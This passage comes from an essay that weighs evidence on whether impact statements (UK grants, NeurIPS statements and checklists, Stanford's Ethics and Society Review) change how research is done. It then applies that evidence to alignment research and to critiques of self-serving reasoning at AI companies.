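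Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela suggest it is better to look in such statements for commitments that constrain the later work. If a proposal starts from a question that users asked, or relies on users to help collect the data, the researchers can't easily ignore those users afterwards, whereas a paragraph about future benefits to society doesn't constrain them. They also point out that researchers have typically settled how they frame the problem by the time they write a proposal, but can still change their methods and analysis. If that's right, even a well-designed statement at the application stage will mostly affect how a project is done.

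### Statements at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asked for statements even later in the research process. In 2020 it required everyone submitting a paper to discuss the broader impact of the work, including possible harms. The research was finished by the time of submission, so the statement could have redirected it only if authors had started thinking about the requirement months earlier.

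In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement. More than 75% believed it played no part in the decision on their paper, and NeurIPS had said it would not reject papers solely because of the statement. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about their impact. The survey was anonymous and circulated online, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings either way.

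In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers in effect declined to provide one, for example by writing "Not applicable". NeurIPS allowed this for very theoretical work, but 75% of papers in the theory category included some discussion anyway.

Authors seemed to write more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, because an author can describe a benefit to healthcare without using any of the listed words. They suggest that some authors may have confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, which are usually meant to sell the work.

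The NeurIPS statements support the sceptic's argument less well than the British ones do. The UK requirement seems to have led applicants to exaggerate because funding depended on the application. Most NeurIPS authors thought that nobody with power over their paper was reading the statement, so they had little reason to exaggerate or to put in effort, and many wrote a quick paragraph. Lowering the stakes alone would therefore not make people reflect more honestly, because many would just spend less time on the statement.

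A few authors made a serious effort. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors worked mainly on this analysis. The statement may well have informed readers, but OpenAI had already trained the model it discussed.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist that included specific questions about crowdworkers' pay and review by an ethics board. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) found that the share of NeurIPS papers using crowdworkers that disclosed payment rose from 12% (4 of 34) in 2020 to 54% (26 of 48) in 2021. The share that disclosed ethics review hardly changed, from 18% to 19%. A specific question can change what authors report, though it doesn't always. Higher disclosure doesn't mean that workers were paid more, but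 someone who expects to report a wage might think twice about paying very little.

*What Limits Us?* (2026) examined 16,067 papers from two language-technology conferences that require a section on limitations, and found only 45 that didn't discuss limitations anywhere. This high compliance is not evidence of reflection, because nearly everyone can write a paragraph about limitations. A count of how many authors ran another experiment because of what they wrote would be more informative.

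A candid answer does not necessarily have consequences either. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" to the NeurIPS checklist question about whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, explaining that it briefly mentions a benefit and does not address any harms. The answer is honest, but an author can give it without doing the thinking that the form was meant to prompt.

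Conferences have tried to stop penalising authors for candour. The reviewers' form for ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), tells reviewers that authors deserve reward for being open about limitations and possible harms. That should help if reviewers follow it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) proposes collecting ethics statements when authors register their abstracts, so that the statements are less of an afterthought. Neither measure can do much about timing, because authors have normally done the research by the time they register an abstract.

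Late criticism from a reader doesn't seem to redirect much research either. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns through later resubmissions, and included interviews. Authors often revised their papers but rarely cited the flags as a reason to redirect the research. This evidence is useful because these authors did get a response from somebody with influence over publication, although it came when the easiest thing to change was the text.

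### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried asking for impact statements earlier, when researchers applied for funding. Applicants to one of its main AI funding programmes had to submit a statement, usually about a page long for smaller grants, on the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. The programme first chose the proposals it wanted to fund on merit. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then read the statements, and the programme released no money until the review process was complete. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year.

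The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent written comments to every team and asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to respond. One team planned to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutors might learn to focus on students who were easy to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked what would stop schools from using the tutors to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity.

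Bernstein and colleagues later surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and got replies from 23 projects. Their charts show 26 answers, presumably because some projects sent more than one. Of the 26 people, 15 (58%) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project, including five who agreed only "somewhat". With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%.

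That interval doesn't account for the 12 projects that didn't reply. If each had sent one answer reporting no influence, the share would fall to 15 of 38, or 39%. If all 12 had reported an influence, it would rise to 71%.

Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects help clarify what "influence" meant. Four named a concrete change they had made. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another how the project dealt with privacy and possible misuse. The biggest change was in a project on buildings and well-being, whose researcher said that "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". That would be a redirected project in the sense used here, though the researcher said "might" and didn't yet have answers.

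Six more interviewees had barely started their work but expected the review to shape it. Most of the rest reported no change. One of them said the panel's concerns could have made a difference, but they were about data the team had already collected.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from writing and how much from the panel. The researcher on the buildings project credited the panel's "pretty strong reaction". On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that the researchers' own statement had left out, which fits Dewar's experience that outsiders notice what planners miss. But people also wrote differently because they knew somebody would read their statements. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

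Four of the six researchers who had to respond to the panel's comments reported an influence on their design, compared with 11 of the 20 who only wrote a statement and read the comments. This difference is too small to support a conclusion. Perhaps reading the comments was enough for many people, or perhaps some of them reported an influence out of politeness. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that wrote a statement and received no comments.

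Researchers at Stanford also played down their doubts. Early statements named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers then asked what principles researchers in the field should follow to reduce the harm, and which design decisions in this project would put them into practice. These questions make it less useful for applicants to argue that a harm is unlikely, but a team can still describe a weak remedy with great confidence. One engineer who had gone through several rounds thought the last was "a little bit like busy work".

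These results warrant caution because they are self-reports collected by the people who designed the scheme, although outside researchers conducted the interviews. Nobody measured what the participating researchers would have done otherwise, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The first year also did not show whether teams kept their commitments, though the organisers were arranging to ask for an update in each project's annual report.

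The review also differed from a theory of impact in that Stanford's researchers had to explain how their work might do harm, not how it might do good. A project that would never benefit anybody could therefore pass easily. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. The evidence concerns changes to project designs and includes no example of a researcher who dropped a project because writing the statement showed them it wasn't worth doing.

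### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | When people wrote | Who answered | What followed a weak answer | Reported effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways to Impact (UK), 2009–2020 | With the grant application, often last | Reviewers and panels, unevenly | Often unclear | Some extra public engagement |
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | With the finished paper | Ethics reviewers, if somebody flagged the paper | No rejection for that reason alone | Some authors valued the reflection |
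| NeurIPS checklist, from 2021 | With the finished paper | Reviewers | Authors could answer "No" and explain | More disclosure of crowdworkers' pay |
| Stanford review, first year | With the grant application | At least two panel members | Money waited for a better plan | Four of 16 interviewees named changes |

The best evidence of changed research comes from Stanford's scheme, the only one that combined an early statement, a reader who responded, and consequences for researchers who answered badly. The comparison is too loose to show that all three are necessary, because the schemes differed in their fields and questions, and only Stanford's organisers interviewed people about specific changes. If someone had asked UK grant applicants the same interview questions, a few might have named changes too.

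The study of ethics flags suggests that critical review has little effect on the choice of research if it comes after the work is done. The UK experience suggests that asking about impact at the application stage isn't enough if panels pay little attention to the answer. Together, these give some reason to think that Stanford's timing and its panel both mattered.

A panel like Stanford's takes a lot of work, though. Bernstein and colleagues thought that even going from 40 proposals to 100 would require a different process, perhaps with staff or postdoctoral researchers filtering out the low-risk ones. A funder could get some of the benefit with less work by having one knowledgeable person reply to each applicant before the decision, as long as the applicant can still change the plan.

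### Which premises hold in alignment research

The premise that researchers choose a project before writing about its impact is true of only some alignment documents. It's true of the research plans at MATS, which scholars write halfway through their projects. It's less clearly true of proposals to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which shortlisted applicants can still revise, and it isn't true of a private note written while deciding between two ideas.

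Many alignment researchers depend on a small number of funders, so the people reading their documents often control money. But a lot of writing about impact appears in public posts whose readers can only comment, though a post can still help its author recruit staff or get a job.

Alignment researchers seem more willing than most to admit failure in public. MIRI did so over its 2017 programme, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so over sparse autoencoders. A sceptic can fairly reply that both announcements came with a decision to work on something else. Writing a theory of impact requires researchers to be frank about a project they want to continue, which is much harder than being frank about one they are leaving.

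Alignment researchers also check each other's reasoning more than the UK councils seem to have checked their grant holders'. Segerie went through Nanda's longlist of reasons for interpretability argument by argument, and commenters replied at length. But people scrutinize arguments more often than they go back to a funded proposal two years later and ask publicly whether each step happened.

So the sceptic's argument is strongest for documents written midway through a project for someone who can fund the rest of it. It is much weaker for private notes written before a project begins, which outsiders know least about.

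### The charge of self-serving reasoning inside AI companies

A more serious accusation is that alignment researchers at AI companies used arguments about impact to justify work that mainly made AI more capable. *What just happened?*, a critical history by somebody who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this went on for years at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It says the future could unfold in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find a scenario in which their preferred project helps, and that money, prestige and the wish to matter then influence which scenario they find convincing.

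One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. The author remembers John Schulman, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, arguing that it counted as alignment work because, roughly, models would be more honest if they could look things up. His argument apparently persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. WebGPT was a direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought a huge amount of money into AI.

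Another example is the argument about "overhangs". If AI companies hold back on some ingredient of progress, such as better training methods, they might later catch up suddenly, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. Some people concluded that it was safer to advance now. According to *What just happened?*, people made this argument for whichever ingredient they were working on and assumed that something else would slow AI down later, but if everyone does this, nothing is left to slow it down.

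Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, has defended the best-known case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He helped develop this method, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. In passages that the critical history quotes, he argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have led to a longer period in which people underestimated AI, followed by "faster and more abrupt change later".

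In reply, the critic cites OpenAI's own results, in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had been trained on examples. These results are good evidence that RLHF made models more pleasant to use. They don't show how the public would have responded to a somewhat worse ChatGPT, or whether another company would have released a good one a few months later. Nobody can rerun those years to check, so such arguments are hard to refute, and people can easily believe the ones that suit them.

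A motive for believing something is not evidence that it's false, either. Christiano's views did not always suit OpenAI. The same history reports, as its author's understanding, that he opposed the company's strategy of scaling up its language models to help with alignment research. The author also isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which the author distrusts. The author's charge is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, whatever the final effect.

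The charge is that reasoning about impact led people to choose worse projects. If it is right, it counts against the companies, but also against the sceptic's view that impact statements are written mainly for show. The arguments for WebGPT seem to have persuaded people to work on it who might otherwise have done something else. The same goes for the overhang argument, if anyone chose a project because of it.

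Most of this reasoning wasn't written as a required statement, so we can't tell from this history whether writing it down earlier would have helped. The overhang argument might have been easier to test if its author had named in advance, in a dated document, the ingredient that would slow AI down later and the evidence that would show it wasn't doing so. Such a document would also have left the author more exposed to criticism. Christiano is the main target of the critique partly because he published so much of his reasoning. The critic thanks him for recording it in enough detail to trace what went wrong, whereas Dario Amodei's long document on scaling, from about 2018, was never released.
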